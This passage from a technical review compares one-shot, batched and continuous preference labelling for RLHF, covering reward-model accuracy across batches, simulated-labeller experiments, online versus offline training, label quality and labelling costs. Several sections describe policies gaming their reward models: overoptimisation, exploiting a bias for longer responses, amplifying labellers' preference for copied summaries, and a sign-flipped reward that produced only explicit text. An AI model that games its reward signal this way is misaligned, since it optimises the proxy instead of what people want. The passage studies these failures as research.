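| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models were right about 55% to 60% of the time on later batches they had not trained on, with one result of 61.9%. Once a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it rose to between 72% and 74%. In interactive chat, accuracy on unseen later batches was 50% to 55%, close to guessing, and rose to between 63% and 67% once those batches were added.

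The reward model improved on a new batch because it was trained on that batch, not just because it had more labels. If extra comparisons of any kind made the model better in general, its accuracy on the September batch would also have risen a lot by December. It rose by less than two points in static chat and less than four in interactive chat.

The figures do not show the gradual decline that "ageing" suggests. The September reward model did as badly on October's comparisons as on December's. If the policy had drifted further from the labelled responses each month, the model should have done worse each time. The sudden drop could come from anything that differs between batches, including the users, their characters, the labellers and the policy. The November reward model did somewhat better on the next batch than its predecessors had on theirs, perhaps because it had trained on a wider variety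 of conversations.

The size of the jumps also calls for some caution. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three labellers judge each pair from a sample of user conversations, then trained reward models on part of the sample and tested them on the rest. Training raised the models' accuracy in predicting a single labeller's choice only from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, and from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three labellers agreed. The rise from 57% to 72% on the October batch is surprisingly large by comparison. Some of it may come from test comparisons that closely resemble the training ones, for example because they share a conversation or a labeller.

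The figures also do not measure how much an old reward model harms a policy. For that, Meta would have had to keep training policies against the September reward model, or against one trained on as many labels as the repeated rounds used in total, all from September, and test the results on users. Meta did not run such a one-shot version.

The team did run a controlled test of fresh prompts. Starting from the same model, they trained one policy on prompts from the latest model's conversations and another on prompts from earlier models' conversations. The policy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Prompts need no human comparison, so a developer could get this benefit without buying new labels. A normal round adds fresh prompts and fresh labels together, so some of the improvement that developers credit to the labels may come from the prompts.

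### Which studies hold the label count fixed

Only Ziegler and colleagues gave both schedules the same total number of human labels, 60,000 for summaries and 5,000 for the style tasks. The follow-up by Bai and colleagues held the training set at about 44,000 comparisons but did not control for the labels needed to produce the policies that wrote the later responses. Branwen and Meta trained no policy on one-shot labels, so they had no one-shot label count to match.

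## Do repeated rounds save labels? Experiments with simulated labellers

In their equal-budget experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy only once because human labels are expensive. With a simulated labeller, researchers can afford to repeat runs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, one run of four rounds took about 35 hours on a single graphics processor, and the researchers repeated most versions of the experiment eight times. A simulated labeller also applies the same standard from the first comparison to the last. This rules out an effect that Bai and colleagues suspected in their project, where later labels may have been better because the labellers had had practice.

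That consistency also makes the experiments less realistic, since people get tired, change their standards and disagree with each other. Some simulated labellers make random choices, but with fixed probabilities. The one that Asghari and colleagues used picks each response with exactly the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives, and their reward models assume the same formula. Its errors don't depend on how many comparisons it has already made. It also answers immediately, so the simulation leaves out the time that people or machines would spend waiting for each other under some schedules.

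### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. Their labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They wanted its preferences to be too complex for the smaller models to copy easily, as human preferences may be. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, maths, summarising and other tasks, with one comparison per prompt.

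The experiments used the one-shot, batched and continuous schedules described at the start, plus a fourth version that added query selection to continuous labelling. This version generated 16 responses to each prompt and used the infomax rule to pick two of them, based on 100 different estimates of the reward from an epistemic neural network.

One-shot labelling kept improving with more labels, but the other three versions did much better with the same number. The version with query selection did best, matching the result of 200,000 one-shot labels with fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues credit continuous labelling and query selection each with large gains, but they quantify the saving only for the two together. They also note that batched rounds improve more on one-shot labelling when the batches are smaller.

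The success of query selection here is a little surprising, because infomax fell far behind double Thompson sampling in the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues. In that experiment, infomax selected from 100 responses generated by a model that never changed, so it could keep selecting poor ones. Here it selected from 16 responses generated by the latest policy, which produced fewer poor responses as it improved, so infomax's main weakness, selecting poor responses, probably did less harm.

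For the earlier prompt about water intake, the most informative pair before training was "positive" and "Neutral." The least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The rule avoids pairs like the second, but plain continuous labelling picks two of the 16 responses at random, so it uses some labels on them.

### What else changed between the versions

The four versions differ in more than when they collect labels, as the table shows. For batched rounds, the numbers of updates and pairs are for the last retraining only.

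| | One-shot and batched | Continuous | Continuous with query selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses generated for each comparison | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Pair shown to the labeller | random | random | most uncertain |
| Policy updates per 64 labels | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training pairs in those updates, counting both orders | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Small positive term in the training signal | no | yes | yes |

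Only two of the steps between versions change mainly one thing. Going from one-shot to batched labelling changes little besides the schedule, so the improvement there is good evidence that fresh labels help. Going from plain continuous labelling to query selection mainly changes which pair the labeller sees. It also gives the reward model a more complex final part, but that did not help the other versions. Going from batched to continuous labelling changes almost everything in the table. The continuous version trains its policy on four times as many pairs per label, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, so some of its advantage could come from this extra training.

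One difference favours the one-shot version. It saves the policy after every 160 updates, about 20 times over a full run, and keeps the copy with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts. This takes roughly 20,000 judgements from the simulated labeller, none of which count towards the 200,000 labels. A developer using human labellers would have to pay for these judgements or choose a copy without them.

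A more serious problem is that the labeller also judges the policies. It is a neural network, so it probably has some mistaken preferences, and a policy that learns them gets a higher win rate. The most label-efficient method learns all the labeller's preferences fastest, including the mistaken ones. People judging the same policies might see a smaller difference between them. Asghari and colleagues do show a real difference in one example. On a school maths problem, the one-shot policy makes an algebra mistake and rejects every answer offered, while the policy trained with query selection reaches the right one. But they chose the example to be simple and extreme, so it is weak evidence about typical responses.

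### Keeping continuous training from collapsing

In earlier forms of continuous training, the policy's win rate fell sharply after some number of batches, which could have eliminated their advantage. Developers can restore a copy saved before the fall, or delay the fall by making each update smaller, but both options gave worse policies than Asghari and colleagues' solution.

Their solution is to add a small positive number, ε, to the training signal. When the policy has written Y and Y′ for the same prompt, the signal for Y becomes

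p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose p is 0.7. Without ε, Y gets +0.20 and Y′ gets −0.20. If ε is 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15. When the two responses are nearly tied, both signals are positive, so training reinforces both.

Adding the same number, ε, to every signal may help because the sampling here considers only the five most probable tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. Adding ε therefore moves probability towards those tokens and away from all the others. This may prevent a problem described earlier for DPO, in which pushing down a bad response frees probability that then goes to text nobody has judged. If the responses were random samples from the policy, adding ε would make no difference on average, because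 each response would be pushed up in proportion to its probability and the pushes would cancel. Asghari and colleagues show that the term works but don't test this explanation.

They also tried continuous labelling without a reward model, training the policy directly on each new comparison, as DPO does. This beat one-shot labelling but fell well short of their method with a reward model. One possible reason is that a reward model lets the policy learn from many responses the labeller never sees, whereas direct training uses only the two in each comparison.

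### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that with a million labels their best method would match one-shot labelling with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. They did not run either experiment. They fitted each method's win rate after n labels to the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each method, and extended the two curves.

Setting the curves equal gives the saving at a given win rate. With b₁ for the best method and b₂ for one-shot labelling, the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where n is the number of labels the best method uses. To go from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. Small errors in that ratio greatly change the estimated saving. If the saving at 20,000 labels is still tenfold, the saving at a million is about 230-fold with a ratio of 1.8 and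 about 5,200-fold with a ratio of 2.6.

The formula also assumes that both methods keep approaching a win rate of 100% without levelling off. For one-shot labelling, the projection extends this assumption to 5,000 times as many labels as the researchers tried. A million labels would also require either new prompts or several comparisons on each of the old ones, and the model might learn less from repeated prompts. The 1,000-fold saving is therefore a guess about curves that no one has observed at that scale, unlike the tenfold saving, which is an experimental result.

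### Fresh labels or more labels

Each round of feedback adds more labels, and the new labels are also more recent. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* partly separates the effects of quantity and recency in four-round experiments. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and the simulated labeller had 7 billion.

By the fourth round, the researchers could train the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a mix of 1,000 drawn equally from all four rounds, or on all 4,000. In each case, they trained the policy afresh from the starting model.

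Using only the newest comparisons gave the much better policies described earlier, and the mix had a similar effect, although neither used more labels than round one. Using all 4,000 comparisons gave still better policies, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This version and the mix both drew equally on the same four rounds, so the gap between them is due to the extra labels.

With the size of the training set held fixed, the mix did slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. A policy that starts again each round produces responses like those of earlier policies during training, and the reward model has to score those too. Whether the mix repeated instructions or used each one only once made little difference.

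The experiments included no one-shot run with 4,000 comparisons, so they don't show that rounds save labels overall. Much of the benefit appeared further from the starting model than developers usually let a policy move. The first round's policy collapsed at about 200 nats, whereas the policies of Bai and colleagues moved a little over 25. Divergences from different models are only roughly comparable, but a developer who stops training early would probably gain less from rounds than these experiments suggest.

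The researchers also tried to avoid retraining on more and more data by combining the reward models from different rounds. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or took the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, combining them was no better than using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both came close to the result from pooling all the comparisons. However, using several reward models slows policy training, since each has to score every response.

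### Why the policy should start again

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice, even though it discards everything the policy learned in the last round. The paper compared restarting with continuing from the latest policy, using the same mix of comparisons for the reward model in both cases. The restarted policies improved every round, but the continued ones overoptimised again in the second, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third or fourth.

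There are two likely causes. Prolonged training had made the continued policy's responses less varied, which left it with few alternatives to learn from. A reward model trained on fresh labels can give low scores to the policy's bad habits, but the policy must still be able to produce something better. The policy had also moved further from the starting model in each round, because the KL penalty measured distance only from where that round began. As the earlier calculation showed, a second run penalised in this way has the same optimum as a single run with half the penalty.

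A compromise was to start each round from an average of the previous round's initial and final policy weights. This gave steady gains but was still behind full restarts after four rounds, and it didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It worked better with the larger reward model, probably because the policies being averaged had overoptimised less.

Restarting is impractical with continuous labelling because it would take thousands of restarts. Developers who label continuously must prevent the damage instead, which may be why the small positive term mattered so much to Asghari and colleagues. With batched rounds, a developer can restart every time, but each round then requires a full training run.

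### Better policies without new labels

Some experiments that seem to favour repeated labelling don't involve any new labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every comparison. The offline policies trained directly on these comparisons. The online policies generated new responses throughout training, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same comparisons, judged them. Both methods therefore relied on the same labels, collected once.

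The online policies still did better on all four datasets, both at a given KL divergence and at their peak. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. Both kinds of policy eventually overoptimised. So sampling from the current policy helps even when the labeller never sees the samples, and when a study finds that repeated rounds beat offline DPO, the benefit may come from sampling rather than from fresh labels.

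Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap. The most obvious was coverage, since an online policy trains on many more kinds of response than a fixed dataset contains. They saved every response the online policy generated, along with the preference model's labels, and trained a new policy on this data offline. Training on the data in its original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the new policy did hardly better than one trained on the original dataset, except on general chat, even though it had trained on all the same responses as the online policy. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm. The benefit seems to come from training a policy on responses close to those it would generate at that point in training.

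Low-quality responses in the original data didn't explain the gap either. When the researchers replaced them with pairs of responses from the fully trained online policy, the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting model. The new responses were excellent but very unlike the offline policy's own. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model, and the original dataset, which resembled that model's writing, was hard to improve on.

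Fresh labels on a strong policy's responses may help little if a developer goes back to the starting model and trains it directly on those labels alone. Using a reward model avoids this problem because it can score the restarted policy's own responses. Keeping the old comparisons in the training set should also help.

The third explanation was that the preference model was better than the offline policies at telling good responses from bad. It was, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the labelled data. But among the offline policies, those better at this were not noticeably better at writing good responses. Offline training also made the preferred responses in the dataset less probable, as in the earlier DPO example, while making the rejected ones even less probable. When policies had to rank pairs of their own responses, none did significantly better than guessing.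 A developer therefore can't count on a policy trained this way to replace labellers in the next round.

The last two explanations for the gap were the form of the loss and the size of the model. The main experiments used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed difference between the two responses' log-probabilities instead of widening it without limit. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a loss that only imitates the better response of each pair, and the gap remained except on general chat. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

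However, both tests gave new support to the coverage explanation. With the imitation loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as training online. With larger policies and the original loss, training on the shuffled data also came closer to the online result on two of three datasets. So coverage explains part of the gap, and perhaps a larger part for today's models, which are often bigger than any in these experiments. No single explanation accounts for the gap on all the datasets.

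### A test with 77,000 labels on each side

Xiong and colleagues tested their theory in an experiment that gave one-shot and repeated methods the same number of labels and also showed how much a policy can improve without new ones. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters, using a 13-billion-parameter model as the labeller. The one-shot methods received 77,000 comparisons of responses from a model trained to imitate good answers. The repeated version began with 25,000 of these comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three rounds of DPO.

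One of the one-shot methods also trains in several steps. It fits a reward model to the fixed comparisons, generates new responses, and keeps a selection that approximates what the best policy would write. The reward model labels pairs of these, and DPO trains the policy on them. Using a single step is inefficient if good responses are rare. With a penalty of 0.1 and a gap of one point between the average and the best response, the selection would accept about one response in 22,000. If the target rose gradually over 11 steps, it would accept about 40% at each step. In the experiment, the policy from the third step performed best.

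The table gives the average score from the simulated labeller, first on prompts like those in training and then on prompts from another dataset.

| Method | Labels from the simulated labeller | Prompts like those in training | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77,000, all at the start | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Selected responses, one step | 77,000, all at the start | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Selected responses, several steps | 77,000, all at the start | 2.59 | 2.41 |
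| DPO in three rounds | 25,000 at the start, 52,000 later | 2.67 | 2.46 |

On prompts like those in training, three rounds raised the score by 0.52 over ordinary DPO. Training in several steps on the original labels alone raised it by 0.44, or 85% as much. On the other prompts, it produced 93% of the three-round gain. GPT-4 preferred the three-round policy to the DPO policy on 65% of prompts like those in training, and preferred the several-step policy to the DPO policy on 57%. On the other prompts, the figures were 59% and 60%. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts of each kind, too few to separate the two methods reliably.

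Response length could explain some of what remains, because reward models often favour longer answers. The policies' average response length grew by 63% between the first and third rounds, and the final responses were about 10% longer than those from the method with several steps.

However, this design may understate the value of new labels. In each new comparison, one response came from the starting model, and Chen and colleagues later found that taking both from the current policy worked slightly better. The three-round version also trained directly on its comparisons, without a reward model to extend them to new responses. Adding a reward model might have given it a larger advantage.

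Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, report a much bigger gap from three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Their preference model reads two responses together and predicts which one wins, rather than scoring each separately, so it can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). In each round they retrained it on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy. Their method, Online ELHF IPO, beat offline IPO in 78% of comparisons, while offline DPO beat offline IPO in 41%. On AlpacaEval 2, the online method's win rate was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO.

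But several advantages of the online method contribute to the gap. Its policy learned from its own samples, which the experiments of Tang and colleagues suggest would have helped even without new labels. Each new comparison also included the best of four responses, chosen in a small tournament. As Ye and colleagues describe it, the labeller itself judges the tournament, which would take three extra comparisons per prompt. The results don't include label totals for the two methods, so they can't show how many labels were saved. They do show that the choice of baseline matters a lot, because three rounds look far better against offline training than against a one-shot method that also learns from its own samples.

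The one-shot version in Asghari and colleagues' experiments meets this harder test, since its policy writes new responses throughout training and a frozen reward model scores them. It still does worse than batched rounds, and a lack of on-policy sampling can't explain the gap, so this comparison is the best simulated evidence that fresh labels help.

### How large the saving is, and when it runs out

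All the studies that collect fresh labels find some benefit, but they disagree on its size. The tenfold saving includes the effects of query selection, extra policy training and the small positive term. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on choosing informative comparisons found two- to fivefold savings, but with a narrower range of prompts. The human labels of Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the schedule alone gives about a twofold saving on summaries, though this estimate is very uncertain. No simulated experiment gives a figure for the schedule alone. Xiong and colleagues found a small difference between using new labels and taking several steps on old ones, which suggests that the saving from the schedule could be modest when the one-shot method is good.

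The results differ even more on when further rounds stop being worthwhile. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, gains shrank after the third round for most methods. Part of this decline is arithmetic if the developer keeps all the old labels. With equal batches, the second round doubles the number of comparisons, the third increases it by half, and the fourth by a third. Each round would therefore make a smaller difference even if every new comparison were as useful as the last. The reward model had also come much closer to matching the simulated labeller by then, so there were fewer errors left to correct.

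Xiong and colleagues still saw a clear improvement in their third round, but they stopped there, as did Ye and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues saw no sign that a few rounds were enough, since batched labelling improved as the batches got smaller. Their prompts were much more varied and their labeller was far larger than the models learning from it, so their reward models probably had more left to learn after three rounds. Three rounds is unlikely to be a general limit. The number worth running seems to depend on how many labels each round adds and how hard the labeller's preferences are to learn.

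In theory, further rounds stop helping once the reward model is stable, meaning that retraining it on labels for the responses of a policy trained against it gives the same reward model. Earlier work on models that change their own data proves that repeated retraining approaches such a point quickly under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* notes that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy. A later round can therefore introduce new errors even after several rounds of improvement.

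## How label quality and labeller effort change across rounds

Experiments that only count labels don't account for differences in label quality or labeller effort. With human labellers, both change as the policy improves, because labellers must choose between responses that are closer in quality and often longer. Labellers also get faster with practice.

### Fourteen weeks of labels at Meta

Labellers made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *LLAMA 2*, 2023). For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses from different versions of the model, and rated the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last four supplied 55% of the total. The researchers trained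 five successive versions of the policy, so the 14 batches amounted to about five rounds.

As the policy improved, the share of choices rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to later models often giving labellers two good responses. The prompts may also have contributed, since Meta asked labellers to start with simple ones and move on to more complex ones.

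The strength of a preference made a large difference to how often the final reward models predicted it correctly.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Both did little better than guessing on the closest pairs. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on these pairs, so part of the error comes from disagreement that no reward model could predict.

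A reward model's accuracy can therefore fall from one batch to the next without the model getting worse. If the four ratings were equally common, the helpfulness model would be right 66% of the time. If a later batch were 10% "significantly better", 20% "better", 30% "slightly better" and 40% "negligibly better", the same model would be right 62% of the time. A shift like this could explain much of the fall from 74% to 67% that Bai and colleagues saw across their three stages in 2022.

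Touvron and colleagues attribute the growing batches partly to new labellers and partly to existing ones becoming more efficient with practice, but they don't say how many comparisons a person made per hour. Each comparison also took more reading, as the combined length of the conversation so far and the two responses rose from about 710 tokens in the first batch to 1,270 in the last. A labeller who read everything would have had to read 1.8 times as fast to make the same number of comparisons per hour.

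### What a close comparison is worth

Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers will pick the better of two responses 55% of the time if its true score is 0.2 points higher, and 88% of the time if it is 2 points higher. A single label gives p(1 − p) units of information about the size of the gap, where p is the chance that the better response is picked. That is 0.25 for the close pair and 0.10 for the uneven pair, so the close pair seems the better use of a label.

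But the developer may only want to know which response is better. For the majority of labels to be right 95% of the time, the number needed is roughly

n = 2.7 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²,

which gives 270 labels for the close pair and 2 for the uneven one. (The formula is crude for such small numbers. A majority of three labels on the uneven pair would be right 96% of the time.)

A more precise estimate of the gap between two responses doesn't always make it clearer which one is better. After 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.20 for the close pair and 0.31 for the uneven pair. The close pair's error is as large as its gap, so either response could still be the better one. The uneven pair has a larger error, but its gap is 2, which leaves almost no doubt about which response is better.

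A reward model can combine what it learns from different pairs. If 270 close pairs all differ in the same way, for example because one response is clearer, it can learn as much from one label on each as from 270 labels on a single pair, but it learns very little if every pair differs in its own way. There is also less to gain from close pairs. Choosing between two responses at random loses half the gap on average, which is 0.1 points for the close pair and 1 point for the uneven one. Labels in late rounds therefore tend to produce small improvements, although by then there may be few large ones left to make.

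If labellers answer at random 20% of the time because they are tired or in a hurry, finding the better response takes about 420 labels for the close pair and 5 for the uneven one. Almost all the extra labels go to close pairs, which are more common in later batches. However, information about the size of the gap falls more for the uneven pair (57%) than for the close one (36%). This is because the size of a large gap is estimated mainly from how often the worse response wins, and random answers raise that rate from 12% to nearly 20%.

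Random answers only make the reward model underestimate gaps in quality, but a habit that labellers share can reverse them, especially when the gaps are small. Suppose labellers choose as if any summary copied from the source were worth an extra 0.5 points. A copied summary that is 0.2 points worse than its rival will then win 57% of the time, and more labels will only make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. A copied summary that is 2 points worse will still lose 82% of the time.

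### Labels in half an hour

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labels typically had to come back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the responses, which left little time for checks. By the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had finished.

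One of the checks also got weaker as the policy changed. Scale mixed test comparisons, on which several trusted labellers had agreed, into the ordinary work. These comparisons all used the starting model's responses, and Ziegler and colleagues note that labellers could tell them apart from the rest once the policy began to write differently. A labeller could then have taken care over the test items and rushed everything else.

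Agreement between labellers was not a reliable sign of quality. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best response out of four 61% of the time. Two labellers did so 46% of the time, but a labeller and a researcher did so only 38% of the time. Labellers may have been following a rule that the researchers did not use. The evidence for this is weak, because the 38% figure has a margin of error of five points and the paper's main text gives the agreement between labellers and researchers as 46%.

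OpenAI describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying.

Training turned this preference into the policy's main behaviour. In the starting model's summaries, about 4% of sentences for Reddit posts and 8% for news articles were copied from the source. Training raised these shares to 71% and 98%. Even a modest preference can have this effect. With the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news, a score advantage of 0.6 points, or 0.6 standard deviations of the scores on the starting model's responses, would raise copying from 8% to 97% at the optimum.

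Fresh labels can strengthen the habit of copying. A pair of summaries trains the reward model to favour copying only if one is copied and the other is not. If 8% of summaries are copied, about 15% of random pairs meet this condition, and with one-shot labelling the share never rises further. With continuous labelling, it reaches 50% when half the summaries are copied. It falls again once almost all of them are copied, but by then labellers see few alternatives. Repeated rounds are good at correcting a reward model that misjudges what labellers prefer, but here the model had correctly learned the labellers' own undesirable preference for copying.

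Ziegler and colleagues concluded that label quality probably limited their results, so they planned to switch to batched rounds. In batched rounds, labels can take days to arrive, which gives a developer time to remove careless workers' labels and read the policy's responses before training again. The researchers could also improve the reward model separately, whereas a bug in any part of the continuous system broke the whole training process.

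One bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write nothing else. OpenAI suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run that is going wrong.

The researchers had expected to need continuous labelling, so they collected the one-shot labels with the same fast turnaround. Collecting them slowly and checking them carefully might have narrowed the gap between the two schedules on summaries.

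### When another round pays for itself

A simple model of the cost of labelling in rounds is

total cost = R · F + N · c,

where R is the number of rounds, F the fixed cost of each, N the number of labels and c the cost per label. The fixed cost includes retraining, generating responses, preparing test items and staff time. Another round pays for itself if it saves more than F/c labels.

Estimates of c, the cost per comparison, vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. In 2024, Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. That would be $7–14 per comparison if Llama 2's label count is a fair guide.

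If a round costs $10,000 and a label costs $1.30, an extra round has to save about 7,700 labels to break even. A project that needs only 5,000 labels in total cannot save that many. For Llama 2, 7,700 labels would have been about 0.5% of the total.

The table shows the total cost of a project that would need 60,000 labels in one round. The twofold saving at four rounds matches the rough estimate from the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues. The other label counts are invented to show diminishing returns.

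| Rounds | Labels needed | $10,000 per round, $1.30 per label | $2,000 per round, $1.30 per label | $10,000 per round, $7 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | $88,000 | $80,000 | $430,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | $72,000 | $56,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | $79,000 | $47,000 | $250,000 |
| 8 | 27,000 | $115,100 | $51,100 | $269,000 |

Two rounds cost the least in total when each round is expensive and labels are cheap, but four cost the least if rounds are cheaper or labels are more expensive. Continuous labelling makes each update very cheap but requires a more complicated system, and this model doesn't include the cost of that added complexity.

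In the model, every label also costs the same and is usable. Later comparisons may cost more because they take longer to read. Early ones may be less useful. In *Preference Data*, Lambert expects developers to throw out more of the first batches because of quality problems. This is a reason to start with a small batch. Meta's first batch held only 0.4% of its labels, so a misunderstanding about the instructions would have wasted few labels.

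Published label counts also leave out the cost of vetting labellers. Ziegler and colleagues paid for answers to test questions and discarded the work of people who did badly. They say that in a short run this can easily cost more than the labels used in training. A developer can spread that cost across several rounds by keeping the same good labellers.

Schedules in industry also reflect how labelling companies work. Lambert describes buyers who are not ready to train when labels arrive, and who must then keep paying for comparisons of models they have little confidence in. Interconnects suggests that developers use several rounds mostly because labels arrive in batches and small training runs reveal problems early. The five rounds for Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1 in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that using several rounds reduces the number of labels needed.

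### Getting more from each labeller

Showing a labeller more responses to each prompt yields more information for the amount of reading, because the labeller reads the prompt only once. In the Reddit task of Ziegler and colleagues, a post could be 500 tokens long and a summary 75. Comparing two summaries means reading 650 tokens for at most one bit of information, while choosing the best of four means reading 800 for at most two. The reading per bit falls by 38%. The saving is smaller when prompts are short and responses long, as in much of chat. Meta had labellers compare pairs of responses for Llama 2 because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

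Labellers can also say how strongly they prefer a response, which takes little extra work once they have read both. Touvron and colleagues used these ratings to change the reward model's loss for a comparison to

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m ),

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, a response that scores only one point higher than its rival adds a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. In one version, m was 1 for significantly better, 2/3 for better, 1/3 for slightly better and 0 for the closest pairs. This raised average accuracy on helpfulness from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins up to three times as large helped a little more on the clearest pairs but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest ones.

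The ratings may be more useful for planning. A forced choice between two nearly equal responses looks the same in the data as a clear win, whereas a rating of "unsure" shows that the gap is small. If labellers rate most of a batch "unsure", the developer knows that more labels of the same kind will add little information for the money.

A third possibility is to ask labellers to correct a response or describe what is wrong with it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this because labellers comparing summaries often have to weigh different faults, such as an error in one against an omission in the other. Two people may disagree about which fault matters more but agree that both are faults, so careless work is easier to detect. A corrected response also shares most of its text with the original, which gives the same advantage that Branwen saw in shared openings. But writing takes longer than choosing,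 and Ziegler and colleagues did not test whether the extra detail was worth the time.

Labellers can also work from a model's suggested answer, but then they may accept it without checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies payment schemes that use planted tasks on which the model deliberately gives a wrong label. Labellers who put in more effort are more likely to catch the error. Such errors, planted among the current policy's responses, should be harder to recognise than Scale's test items were in 2019.

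### Model judges in later rounds

A developer can avoid the problem of tired labellers by having a model make the later comparisons. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter policy. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets, then ran three iterations with 20,000 prompts in each. The policy wrote several responses to every prompt, the reward model ranked them without any new human labels, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO.

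The final policy won 31.3% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for one-shot DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, it scored 29.1%, compared with 22.4% for one-shot DPO. Dong and colleagues suggest that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, so it can give high scores to good responses that the policy can't yet write reliably. They also halved the training time and saw no loss in quality when they continued from the latest policy in each iteration but still measured the KL penalty from the starting model.

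Because the reward model never changed, this was one-shot labelling with fresh sampling, which also improved the policies of Tang and colleagues.

The fixed reward model had a bias towards longer responses that the policy could exploit. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with response length, but the trained policy's responses became significantly longer than the starting model's. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty for length, which requires someone to notice the problem first. They could also raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8%, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly. To choose which policy to present, they had people evaluate responses to randomly chosen prompts.

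### Dividing labels between people and models

More recent work still uses human labellers but gives them fewer comparisons. In *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a language model first labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs. A label is probably right if the scores strongly support it and probably wrong if they strongly contradict it, in which case the method reverses it without asking anyone. People then check the remaining pairs, starting with those whose labels are most likely wrong, and the cycle repeats.

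The method matched the accuracy of full human labelling on Anthropic's dialogues and on TL;DR with human labels on 6–7% of the pairs, or about 4,000 labels for a set of 60,000 pairs. Policies trained on the resulting labels did better than policies trained on all the human labels, perhaps because the method reduced the effect of some of the labellers' mistakes.

These savings came from existing pairs, not from the responses of a policy that changes each round. Pairs that are hard for a model may also be the close ones on which people disagree, in which case a single human label is weak evidence of which response is better. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports large gains from choosing comparisons adaptively when human labels are scarce, which fits the case for query selection.

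Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data bought with the same amount of money. Models produced both the responses and the labels for the synthetic comparisons, which cost about $0.01 each for helpfulness and $0.02 each for summaries. For helpfulness, $100 bought 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 synthetic ones. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data.

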